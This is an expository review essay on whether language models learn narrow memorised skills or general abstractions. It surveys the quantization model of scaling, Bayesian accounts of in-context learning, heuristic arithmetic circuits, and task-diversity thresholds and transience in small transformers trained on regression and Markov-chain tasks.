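As language models grow, their average loss falls along a smooth curve. It is natural to read this as one general ability getting steadily better. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, showed that a large number of separate skills, each arriving suddenly, could produce the same curve. They make three assumptions:

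1. Predicting text depends on a list of discrete skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. At any time, a model either has a given quantum or lacks it.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.
3. The frequencies with which predictions need the quanta follow a power law, so a few quanta are needed constantly and most very rarely.

Under the third assumption, the probability that a randomly chosen prediction needs quantum number $k$ is

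$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how quickly the frequencies fall, and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that each prediction needs exactly one quantum, and that learning it lowers the loss on those predictions from $b$ to $a$. A model with the first $n$ quanta then has an average loss of

$$L_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} a\,p_k + \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} b\,p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

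The first sum covers predictions whose quantum the model has, and the second covers the rest. Replacing the tail of the second sum with an integral gives the expression on the right. The loss cannot go below $a$, and the part above $a$ shrinks as $n^{-\alpha}$.

If $\alpha = 0.5$, the most common skill accounts for 38% of predictions, and the hundredth for about one in 2,600. A model that has learned the 100 most common skills lacks the skill it needs for just under 8% of predictions. With 400 skills that share falls to just under 4%, and with 1,600 to just under 2%, so learning four times as many skills halves the remaining loss. The model still learns each skill suddenly, but by the hundredth the steps are far too small to see in the average loss.

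Rarer skills also take more text to learn. If a model must see a skill used a fixed number of times before learning it, the data needed to reach skill $n$ grow as $n^{\alpha+1}$. In the example, four times as many skills take eight times as much data. Real language models improve much more slowly than the model in the example. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083, which means halving the remaining loss would take more than 4,000 times as many skills.

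They first tested the idea on artificial data. Each input was a string of bits in which one part identified a subtask and the other held 100 random bits. For each of 500 subtasks, the network had to report whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The three bits differed between subtasks, and the frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. On each subtask, the loss stayed level for a while and then dropped sharply. Larger networks and networks trained on more data solved more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

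This experiment shows that the proposed mechanism can work. But Michaud and colleagues built the separate subtasks and the power law into the data, so the experiment can't show whether natural language has the same structure.

### Evidence from language models

For language, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of text. The models had from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to vectors. On some tokens the loss fell sharply at one model size, which fits the theory well, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that predicting these tokens needs several quanta, much as many genes can influence one trait. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any gradual curve can be explained by assuming enough hidden steps. They acknowledge that a smooth process might be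 a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one training run of each size.

They then looked for the quanta themselves. If a model uses the same machinery for two predictions, training on either one should push its weights in a similar direction. They calculated these directions, called gradients, for 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, then grouped tokens with similar gradients. Many groups made sense as skills. One contained various numbers, each the correct continuation of a number sequence.

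The theory also predicts how big the groups should be. On a logarithmic plot of size against rank, an exponent of 0.083 implies a slope of about −1.08. The team measured a slope of −1.24 and considers this a rough match, since they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

The match is weak evidence. An uncertainty of 0.2 around −1.24 allows any $\alpha$ between 0.04 and 0.44. To halve its remaining loss, a model would need to learn about five times as many skills at the upper end of that range and more than 30 million times as many at the lower end. Most of the groups also consisted of predictions of a single token, and word frequencies in ordinary text follow a power law with a slope near −1, so the sizes of the groups may partly reflect how common the words are.

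The theory could be right without the skills being narrow. Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as an indivisible module that might retrieve a fact or implement an algorithm. A quantum could therefore be as narrow as a fact about one town or as general as an induction head, which works for any repeated token. The narrow-skills view also requires that most quanta have limited use and that learning one does little to help with another. The simple version of the theory assumes that quanta are independent, but Michaud and colleagues say that a hierarchy, in which some depend on others, might be more realistic. Such a hierarchy would allow a lot of transfer. Whether real models acquire skills in the predicted order is a separate question, which researchers have tested by following models through training.

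### Examples that select a task

A model with a stock of skills needs to tell which one a prompt calls for. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that in-context learning consists of working this out. A typical document has a hidden theme or structure that holds from one sentence to the next. A biography, for example, often gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Inferring the structure helps a model predict the rest of the document, so training rewards this inference. Given a few-shot prompt, the model makes the same kind of inference about what the examples have in common.

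Xie and colleagues call the hidden structure a concept. If $\theta$ stands for a concept, the model's prediction is

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\;p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})\;d\theta$$

The first factor is the model's prediction given the concept $\theta$, and the second is the probability of that concept given the prompt. The integral averages the predictions over all the concepts in training, weighted by these probabilities. Adding an example to the prompt changes the weights but doesn't add a new concept.

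Here is a made-up case with just two concepts, "give the opposite" and "give a related word". The first starts with a weight of 1%, and an antonym pair is ten times as probable under it as under the second. After "clean →", the probability of "dirty" is 80% under the first concept and 10% under the second.

| Antonym pairs in the prompt | Weight on "give the opposite" | Probability of "dirty" |
|---|---|---|
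| 0 | 1% | 11% |
| 1 | 9% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% |
| 3 | 91% | 74% |
| 4 | 99% | 79% |

The model's knowledge of opposites is the same in every row, although the sevenfold rise in the probability of "dirty" makes it look as if the model is learning about them. The 80% in the first concept never changes, and no number of examples can push the probability of "dirty" above it.

Real few-shot prompts are a harder case because they differ from the training text. A biography that says "Albert Einstein was German" would not usually continue with "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian". Xie and colleagues proved that the model can still identify the right concept, $\theta^*$, if each example carries enough information to outweigh the confusion caused by the unusual transitions between examples. After $n$ examples, the evidence for another concept relative to $\theta^*$ is $\exp(n \cdot r_n(\theta))$, where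 $r_n(\theta)$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If this average converges to a negative number, the evidence for the other concept shrinks exponentially. In the made-up case, it shrinks tenfold with each pair.

The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept appeared in training. To test trained networks, Xie and colleagues generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and produces a token at each step. Accuracy on few-shot prompts rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts.

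They also removed parts of the set-up. A transformer trained on text from one concept didn't learn in context, and neither did one trained on random sequences that contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. In-context learning also failed when they trained a model on the usual five concepts and tested it on five new ones. The selection account predicts this last result, since a model can only select concepts it learned in training.

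The small models also shared some of GPT-3's quirks. Reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, and in some settings a model did better with no examples than with a few. LSTMs, an older type of network without attention heads, learned the tasks better than transformers did. So at least in this setting, in-context learning doesn't require induction heads.

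However, five concepts are very few. If a network can do well in training by telling five cases apart, training does little to push it towards a general method. Training on thousands of concepts might give a different result. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes research in which transformers behaved like a Bayesian predictor and still generalised to kinds of function absent from training. In other experiments, some models failed on mixtures of the functions they were trained on.

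Another objection is that language models don't follow the rules of probability closely enough. When the order of the data doesn't matter, a consistent Bayesian predictor should have the martingale property, which means its predictions don't change on average when it receives samples from them as further data. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence from the same year that large language models violate this property. The violation counts against the claim that in-context learning is exact Bayesian inference, but less against the selection account in general, since a model could select among known tasks and still weigh the evidence badly.

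The selection account is also compatible with considerable abstraction, because the task a prompt selects may itself be general. For example, a prompt may select the ABA rule in Llama-3.1 70B, which works for any tokens. Xie and colleagues similarly consider that a concept might combine a subject matter with an operation such as copying or reordering. A model that had learned the operations separately could then handle combinations missing from its training data. The selection account therefore limits which tasks a prompt can call up, but we have to look inside the model to find out how general each task is.

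### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Arithmetic is a good test because it has a known general method. The procedure children learn for adding and subtracting on paper works for any pair of numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and found no such procedure. They describe the mechanism as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each give only part of the answer.

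Their most detailed results are for Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers. They used activation patching to find the components that matter:

1. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position.
2. Perceptrons in the second half of the model respond to patterns in those numbers. One neuron (a single unit of a perceptron) is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to properties such as an even first number.
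3. Many active neurons each raise the logits of the answers that fit their pattern. The correct answer, 158, fits many patterns at once and so gets the highest total.

A language model can work out 226 − 68 by combining the effects of several neurons, none of which determines the answer alone. Suppose one neuron makes answers from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for answers that end in 8, and a third for answers from 140 to 160. The only answer that all three make more likely is 158.

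About 200 neurons in each layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a recognisable type of rule. When they disabled all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the prompts where that rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Other rules still favoured the right answer, which is why accuracy didn't fall to zero. Disabling the rules relevant to a particular prompt together did much more damage than disabling the same number of unrelated neurons.

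The team also followed Pythia-6.9B through training to see whether these rules had replaced an earlier method. They started at step 23,000 of 143,000, the first saved version that was good at arithmetic. The final set of rules built up gradually from there, and at every stage, disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. They found no sign of a different method at any point.

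This supports the narrow-skills view because the models learned a collection of partial rules even though a short general procedure exists. With these rules, Llama3-8B still gets some sums wrong, usually because the relevant neurons promote the right answer too weakly. The four operations share only some of the rules, and about 45% of the important neurons for each operator matter only for that operator.

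But the rules are much more general than memorised sums. About 26,000 subtractions of whole numbers up to 1,000 have a result between 150 and 180, and one neuron can help with all of them. Nikankin and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and a true algorithm. They note that the models they studied store a number such as 226 as one token, which makes digit-by-digit methods hard to learn. Models that split numbers into digits might use a different method.

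### The same rules in unrelated texts

Every prompt in that study was a bare sum followed by an equals sign, so the prompts couldn't show whether the rules also work in other kinds of text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on this from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic. It uses a second network trained to imitate Haiku's perceptrons. The second network's units, called features, are easier to interpret than neurons.

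"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found two main pathways for "36+59=". One estimates that the sum is about 92. The other uses a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 to determine that the answer ends in 5. Combining them gives 95. This closely resembles a bag of heuristics, with a memorised table for single digits and a rough estimate of size.

The team then searched for other texts that activate the "6 plus 9" feature. One was a table of astronomical measurements, in which an observation began at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number should be about 45. Another was a table of costs that rose by the same amount each month. The feature also responded to citations of a journal called *Polymer*, although nothing in them looks like a sum. Volume 36 came out in 1995, and because the volumes are yearly, the year is always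 the volume number plus 1959. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, so the model was using the feature to work out the date.

The feature computes only the last digit of certain sums, but it counts as an abstraction because it does so in texts that have almost nothing else in common. A bag of heuristics can therefore contain many small abstractions. The reuse also suggests transfer, because text that strengthened the feature in one setting could improve predictions in the others. Lindsey and colleagues didn't observe training, so they can't say whether this happened.

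Another of their results is more favourable to the narrow-skills view. When they asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method, including carrying the 1, but its internal features showed no trace of that method. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. If so, it could describe a fully general procedure but didn't use it, at least for a sum it could answer at once.

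The evidence of reuse comes from a few examples. Lindsey and colleagues found the method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to publish. The second network also imitates the first imperfectly, so the experiment with the changed year is more convincing than the diagrams of connections. These cases are enough to show that a narrow rule can have wide uses, but not to estimate what share of a model's rules do.

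### Training in one environment at a time

The most practical argument for the narrow-skills view comes from how companies train their models. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) pointed out that AI laboratories spend heavily on teaching particular skills. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. Specialist companies build environments where models practise tasks such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes part of the progress on benchmarks to billions of dollars paid to experts to write questions and sample answers aimed at the abilities being tested. This is close to what Chollet meant by buying skill.

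Patel argues that training models on each piece of software in advance is pointless if they will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't. People don't rehearse every program they might need, and Patel thinks the laboratories' spending on this training shows that they expect their models to go on generalising poorly. He sees the same problem in robotics. A person can quickly learn to operate today's robots by remote control and do useful work with them, so the hardware is good enough. But developers lack a system that learns as quickly as the person does, and they make up for it by collecting data in thousands of homes.

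Patel answers two objections. The first is that laboratories need this crude training only to build an automated AI researcher, which will then discover a better way to learn. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades, and adds that an AI researcher wouldn't need to practise making PowerPoint slides. The second objection is that teaching a skill once, before release, is cheaper than having every copy of the model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but he thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company or even one day. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. A laboratory could train a model to do that, but doing the same for every small task in every workplace would be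 uneconomic.

The objection about cost is stronger than Patel allows, at least as a reply to the claim that models learn only narrow skills. Surgeons train for years, and this doesn't show that they can't generalise. Direct practice is worth paying for whenever it improves on what transfer alone would provide, and a small improvement in a popular product can justify a large expense. Some of what a model learns in these environments may also be useful elsewhere. For instance, training on mathematics and programming problems can lead models to break a problem into steps and to go back when an approach fails.

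Patel's argument is also mainly about learning that lasts. A model might form quite general abstractions in training, use them to learn a new task from its prompt, and lose what it learned when the prompt is gone. It would then be a poor employee for the reasons he gives, but it would not be a collection of narrow skills. A laboratory could test how narrow the skills are by training a model in some environments, then comparing it with a copy that skipped this training in environments new to both. If the trained model did no better than the copy, that would be much stronger evidence for the narrow-skills view than the size of the budget.

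## The view that memorised and general solutions compete during training

Xie and colleagues' transformers failed on new concepts, but had trained on only five. Training on thousands of tasks can give a different result. On the third view of in-context learning, training can produce either of two solutions. A memorising solution treats every prompt as one of the training tasks, while a generalising solution works out the task from the prompt, even if that task was absent from training. Which one a network uses depends on its data and on how long it trains. Researchers have tested this mainly with small transformers and artificial tasks, because they can then write down both solutions exactly and check which one the network's predictions match.

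### A regression task with two ideal predictors

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear functions. Each prompt lists points from one function, and the network has to predict the output for one more input. Output number $j$ is

$$y_j = w^\top x_j + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $x_j$ is a list of eight random numbers, $w$ is a list of eight slopes, and $\varepsilon_j$ is random noise with a variance of 0.25. A task is one choice of $w$. Before training, the team drew a pool of $M$ tasks from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve centred on zero), and every training prompt used a task from this pool. Each prompt had new inputs and noise, so the network could memorise the slopes but not whole prompts.

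If the task always comes from the pool, the best predictor uses a weighted average of the pool's slopes:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} q_i\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} q_i}, \qquad q_i = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(y_j - w^{(i)\top}x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

The pool's tasks are $w^{(1)}$ to $w^{(M)}$, $k$ is the number of examples in the prompt, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. A task gets a large weight $q_i$ if it fits the examples closely. This is the memorising solution. It is still a form of in-context learning, because it uses the examples to identify the task, and it is the kind of selection that Xie and colleagues described.

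If the task could be any draw from the bell curve, the best predictor is ridge regression on the prompt:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{gen}} = \left(X^\top X + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The rows of $X$ are the example inputs, $y$ lists their outputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Without the $\sigma^2$ term, the formula would give the ordinary line of best fit. The term pulls the estimate towards zero, because noisy examples are weak evidence and slopes near zero are the most common under the bell curve. This is the generalising solution, and it doesn't depend on the pool.

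A small example shows how much the two solutions can differ. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, the pool contains only the slopes +1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt has two examples, both with $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$.

1. The slope +1 misses each example by 0.5. The squared misses add up to 0.5, so its weight is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.368.
2. The slope −1 misses each example by 1.5. The squared misses add up to 4.5, so its weight is $e^{-9}$, or about 0.0001.
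3. The memorising solution averages +1 and −1 with these weights and gets a slope of about 0.999.
4. The generalising solution divides $1 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.5$ by $1 + 1 + 0.25$ and gets about 0.444.

If +1 and −1 are the only possible slopes, the memorising solution's estimate of 0.999 is almost exactly right, and noise happened to lower both outputs by 0.5. If the true slope is 0.5, which isn't in the pool, the memorising solution is off by about 0.5 and the generalising solution by less than 0.06. Extra examples wouldn't help the memorising solution. After 20 copies of the same point, its estimate is even closer to 1, while ridge regression gives 0.494.

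### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues trained their main network, which had eight layers, for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 prompts, with up to 16 examples per prompt. With a pool of up to about 64 tasks, the network closely matched the memorising solution, so it did very well on the pool's tasks and badly on new ones. With larger pools, its errors on new tasks fell gradually towards those of ridge regression.

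The team found a sharper boundary by keeping the pool fixed and giving the network more prompts per task. With pools of up to $2^{14}$ tasks (16,384), the extra training led to more memorising, as expected. With $2^{15}$ tasks (32,768) or more, it made the network behave more like ridge regression, both on the pool's tasks and on new ones. The task-diversity threshold for this network therefore lies between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks.

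The threshold depends on the set-up. In a smaller, four-layer network, it was between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. In a larger, 12-layer network, it rose from about $2^{14}$ to $2^{16}$ as the number of slopes per task rose from 8 to 32. This increase is modest, because the range of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of slopes. Weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights a little at each step, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.

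Generalisation above the threshold is puzzling because training minimises error on the pool's tasks, and the memorising solution has the lowest possible average error on them. A network that behaves like ridge regression has a higher training loss, and it does better only on tasks outside the pool, which never appear in training.

Raventós and colleagues checked three simple explanations:

- **The pool might be so large that the two solutions give the same answers.** But near the threshold, the memorising solution still did much worse than ridge regression on new tasks. The network didn't.
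- **The network might store the tasks imprecisely, and the blur might help with new ones.** The team therefore blurred the memorising solution by the amount that worked best on new tasks. With pools of moderate size, the network still did better.
- **Training might have been too short.** But when the team trained small networks for 2 million steps, four times as long as before, the threshold stayed where it was.

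The selection account of in-context learning describes the networks with small pools almost perfectly, but it can't explain how networks with large pools solve new tasks they have nothing stored for. These tasks are new only in that their slopes differ from those used in training. They are still linear functions, and their slopes are drawn from the same bell curve.

### In-context learning that fades

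The general solution can also appear and then fade within a single training run, an effect called transience. Singh, Chan and colleagues found this in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), using the same handwritten characters as Chan and colleagues had a year earlier. During training, the network could always answer correctly in either of two ways. It could copy the label from the context, because three of the eight labelled images in each sequence showed the same character as the query, or it could learn the labels in its weights, because each character kept the same label throughout training.

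The network first learned to copy from the context, then slowly lost this ability and came to rely on its weights, while the training loss kept falling. Chan and colleagues had stopped training after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked in this setting, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. This decline in copying is surprising because copying was already enough to solve the training task completely. It also means that a falling training loss doesn't guarantee that a network is keeping its general abilities.

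Deeper networks lost in-context learning at about the same rate as shallow ones, but the variety of the data made more difference. Singh and colleagues compared two datasets of 256,000 images, one with 12,800 characters and 20 images of each, the other with 1,600 characters and 160 images of each. In-context learning was stronger and faded more slowly with more characters, so the number of different things to memorise mattered more than the amount of data, which fits the regression results. When the team replaced the images with token vectors from the first Llama models, in-context learning also faded whenever it emerged.

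The memorising solution depends less on the context in this task than in regression. It recalls the label of the queried character and doesn't need the context, so it is pure in-weights learning. Both experiments raise the questions of why a network would learn a general solution that isn't needed to minimise the training loss, and why it might later lose that solution.

### Two circuits that learn at different speeds

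The threshold may exist because the network runs out of room to memorise. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, tested this on a simplified version of the character task. Each item is a random vector with a label of +1 or −1, and the context holds 100 labelled items, one of which is the query. A one-layer transformer memorised the labels when the training pool had far fewer than about 10,000 items, and learned to copy them from the context when the pool had far more.

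They then built an even simpler model in which the two solutions are separate parts that add up:

$$z = \phi(x) + g\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\ell_j$$

A positive $z$ means that the model favours the label +1. The first term is the output of a perceptron that sees only the query, $x$, and can only memorise. The second comes from an attention head that gives weight $a_j$ to item $j$ in the context and reads its label, $\ell_j$. The number $g$ sets how strongly the copied label counts, and $N$ is the number of items in the context. Another number, $\beta$, sets how sharply attention picks out the item that matches the query. Early in training, it grows at the rate

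$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c}{N}\, g\, e^{\beta}$$

Here $c$ is the average probability that the perceptron alone gives to the wrong label. It starts near one half and falls towards zero as the perceptron memorises. The two parts share no parameters, but they compete because both learn from the same errors. Once the perceptron gets most answers right, little error is left to train the attention head. The factor $e^\beta$ also explains why in-context learning appears suddenly, since $\beta$ grows very slowly at first but each increase speeds up the next.

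Which solution the model learns depends on which forms first. The time the head takes to form is proportional to the length of the context, $N$. In separate experiments with perceptrons alone, Nguyen and Reddy found that the time to memorise grew roughly as the number of items to the power 0.7. If the threshold is the point where the two times are equal, it should grow as $N$ to the power 1/0.7, or 1.43. They measured an exponent of 1.41 in the original transformer. Doubling the length of the context therefore raises the threshold by a factor of about 2.7.

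This is good evidence for a race, because the prediction depends on a number measured in a different network. The perceptrons could also memorise pools of up to 50,000 items, so limited capacity can't explain a threshold near 10,000. Close to the threshold, the result depends on the random starting weights. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks that differed only in these weights, and almost all either learned to copy early or never did.

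On this account, in-context learning fades because the perceptron keeps memorising, though more slowly, after the head has learned to copy. If training also penalises large values of $g$, copying reduces the loss by less and less as the perceptron improves, and the penalty shrinks $g$. Without the penalty, in-context learning doesn't fade in the simple model.

This explanation is harder to reconcile with Singh and colleagues' finding that penalising large weights throughout the network made in-context learning fade less, at least up to a point. Nguyen and Reddy had to penalise the attention head more heavily than the perceptron to make in-context learning fade. They suggest that in larger networks a general penalty affects several circuits in ways that are hard to separate. That is possible, but their account of transience is still less secure than their account of the threshold.

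### A trade-off between fit and complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the same results without describing any circuits. It treats training as weighing evidence for the two solutions. The memorising solution fits the training data better, but it is more complex because it has to store every task. If a network starts with a bias towards simple solutions, it should learn the general one first and switch to the memorising one when enough evidence has built up.

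They express the balance after $n$ training steps as

$$\eta = \gamma\, n^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta C$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising solution's loss is on the training tasks, and $\Delta C$ is how much more complex it is. The constants $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ describe how fast the evidence accumulates. The network's prediction mixes the two solutions, with a weight of $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on the memorising one and the rest on the general one. When $\eta$ is zero, the weights are equal, so in the small case with slopes of +1 and −1, the network would estimate a slope halfway between 0.999 and 0.444, or about 0.72.

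Transience follows directly, because the first term grows throughout training and the second doesn't. The changeover comes at

$$n^* = \left(\frac{\Delta C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

Adding tasks delays the switch from the general solution to the memorising one, because it makes the memorising solution more complex and shrinks its advantage in loss. The advantage shrinks because a larger pool of tasks more closely resembles the bell curve they are drawn from. The delay therefore grows faster than the number of tasks. On this account, a task-diversity threshold depends largely on when the researchers stop training. By then, models trained on few tasks have already switched to memorising, while those trained on many are still far from switching.

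Wurgaft and colleagues measured each solution's complexity by compressing the code and data it needed and taking the size of the smallest file. They then fitted three constants to the outputs of transformers trained on regression, classification and a task about drawing balls from urns. The formula predicted the networks' outputs very well, explaining 97% of the variance in regression on average, and it also worked for combinations of pool size and training time that they hadn't used for fitting. Networks with wider perceptrons memorised more, which in the formula corresponds to a smaller penalty for complexity.

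Their measure of complexity is the weakest part. They acknowledge that the size of a compressed file may not reflect how hard a solution is for a transformer to implement. In three classification settings, they also had to multiply the general solution's code size by five to get good predictions. A formula that predicts outputs also can't show whether a network contains two solutions and mixes them, or has one mechanism that behaves like a mixture.

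### Separate circuits inside one network

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains and examined how the networks worked internally. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain they used had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities, and each training sequence came from one chain in a fixed pool.

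A network can solve this task in four ways. It can recognise a chain from the pool or estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, and it can do either by counting single states or pairs of neighbouring states. Gibson and colleagues saw all four, then ablated one connection at a time and found a different circuit for each.

The two circuits that use pairs have little in common. The general circuit is an induction head, which here averages over all earlier matches. In the memorising circuit, the second attention layer averages information about all pairs in the sequence into a single vector, which identifies the chain. A perceptron then combines this vector with the current state to retrieve the stored probabilities. When the team copied the vector from a sequence of chain B into a run on chain A, the network made predictions for chain B.

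The vector here passes a causal test much like the one Todd and colleagues used for function vectors, yet it belongs to the memorising circuit. The team's decoding analysis indicates that it represents which chain is likely, not the pair frequencies. So a compact vector that switches a model between tasks isn't enough to show that the model can learn new tasks. But such vectors don't prove memorising either, because a simplified version of this circuit could also generalise with some architectures.

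Whether the model memorised or learned an induction head depended on another threshold, at about 94 chains. Gibson and colleagues tested whether this threshold depends on how quickly each solution is learned. When they slowed only the learning of the induction head, the threshold roughly doubled. When they made memorising easier by giving a perceptron the identity of the chain each sequence came from, the threshold rose tenfold. Slowing the induction head left the architecture unchanged, so the speed of learning must matter, as Nguyen and Reddy had proposed for a simpler network.

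### The general solution as unfinished memorising

Most explanations of transience, including later work by Singh and others (2025), involve competing circuits. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue that transience doesn't require separate circuits. They studied the regression task with kernel machines, which predict the output for a new prompt from the outputs of similar training prompts. The measure of similarity is fixed before training, so a kernel machine can't develop circuits or new internal features. The kernel machines still generalised first and then memorised.

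They explain this by writing the memorising solution as a sum of terms, from simple to complex. Kernel machines learn the simple terms first:

1. The first term depends only on the average task in the pool. A machine that has learned nothing else gives every prompt the same slopes.
2. The next important term compares the inputs and outputs in the prompt. It moves the estimate from the average task towards the prompt's own task, whether or not that task is in the pool.
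3. The later terms depend on finer statistics of the pool. They pull the estimate towards the nearest stored task.

After the second stage, the estimated slopes are on average about

$$\hat{w} \approx \hat{\mu} + \frac{L}{L+d+1}\,(w - \hat{\mu})$$

Here $\hat{\mu}$ is the average task in the pool, $w$ is the true task, $L$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of slopes. With 16 examples and eight slopes, this estimate covers 64% of the distance from the average task to the true one, so it is close to the general solution but doesn't reach it. On this account, a network that generalises is underfitting, because it has learned only part of the memorising solution so far. The account also explains why a network would learn something its training doesn't reward, since every step towards the general solution is also a step towards the memorising one.

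The theory makes the unusual prediction that, for task diversity, the shape of the task pool should matter more than its size. In the small case, the pool of slopes +1 and −1 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, like the standard bell curve. Both distributions are also symmetric, so they first differ in kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. A learner that has picked up only the mean and variance of the pool therefore can't tell these two slopes from a full bell curve.

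Turnbull and Simon first tested this with tasks that had three slopes each. They chose just four tasks, whose mean and variance matched the bell curve's in every direction. Trained on these, a simple network with fixed features learned to handle new tasks almost perfectly, and it still hadn't memorised the four after a billion samples.

Turnbull and Simon then trained 12-layer transformers, which can develop circuits, on pools of 256 tasks. When the tasks were drawn at random from the bell curve, the network first generalised and then memorised. It switched to memorising later when the pool was adjusted so that its kurtosis was much closer than usual to the bell curve's. When the two matched exactly, the network kept generalising until the end of training. The memorising solutions for the three pools had only slightly different errors on new tasks, so Turnbull and Simon conclude that this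 difference did not cause the change in timing.

This is a serious problem for any explanation that depends only on the number of tasks, since all three pools had the same number. It is less of a problem for the idea of separate circuits, because the transformer experiment shows when memorising begins but not how the network does it. Gibson and colleagues also found distinct circuits in transformers trained on a different task. Both findings could be right if the statistics of the pool determine how quickly a memorising circuit can form. However, the work with kernel machines shows that a rise and fall in generalisation isn't by itself evidence of two circuits.

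Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, also defined task diversity by something other than the number of tasks. They found a similar change from specialised to general solutions in transformers trained on linear functions.

### Whether memorising always returns

The explanations differ most clearly on what would happen if training never stopped. Raventós and colleagues found that networks above the threshold kept getting closer to ridge regression and behaved much like networks trained on unlimited tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that this continues indefinitely. In their experiments with 256 or 512 tasks, networks that still generalised well were approaching both solutions, but approaching the memorising one faster. Measuring only the distance to ridge regression would not reveal this.

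Both observations can be correct, since a network can move towards two solutions at the same time. Wurgaft and colleagues think such networks would probably turn away from the general solution eventually, but they infer this from the trend and haven't seen it happen in every case. In their formula, the changeover time can also approach infinity when the two solutions give nearly the same answers.

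Gibson and colleagues propose a definite limit. They measured the time from the appearance of the induction head until the training loss fell below what any general solution could achieve, which is a sure sign of memorising. This time increased steeply with the number of chains, $K$, roughly as

$$\Delta\tau \propto (K_2 - K)^{-2}$$

The best estimate of $K_2$ was about 7,000 chains, and a separate estimate, based on the share of chains that networks had memorised, was similar. Going from 3,500 chains to 5,250 would halve the distance to this limit and so make the general solution last four times as long. The researchers hypothesise that above 7,000 chains the network can't reliably store and retrieve them, so it never goes back to memorising.

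If this is right, speed and capacity both matter, but at different numbers of chains. Below about 94 chains, the network memorises first. Between 94 and 7,000, it learns the general solution first, but that solution later fades. Above 7,000, the general solution stays. The upper limit is much harder to establish than the lower one because training has to stop at some point, and a very steep increase in the time before the general solution fades looks much like that time becoming infinite.

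### From toy tasks to language models

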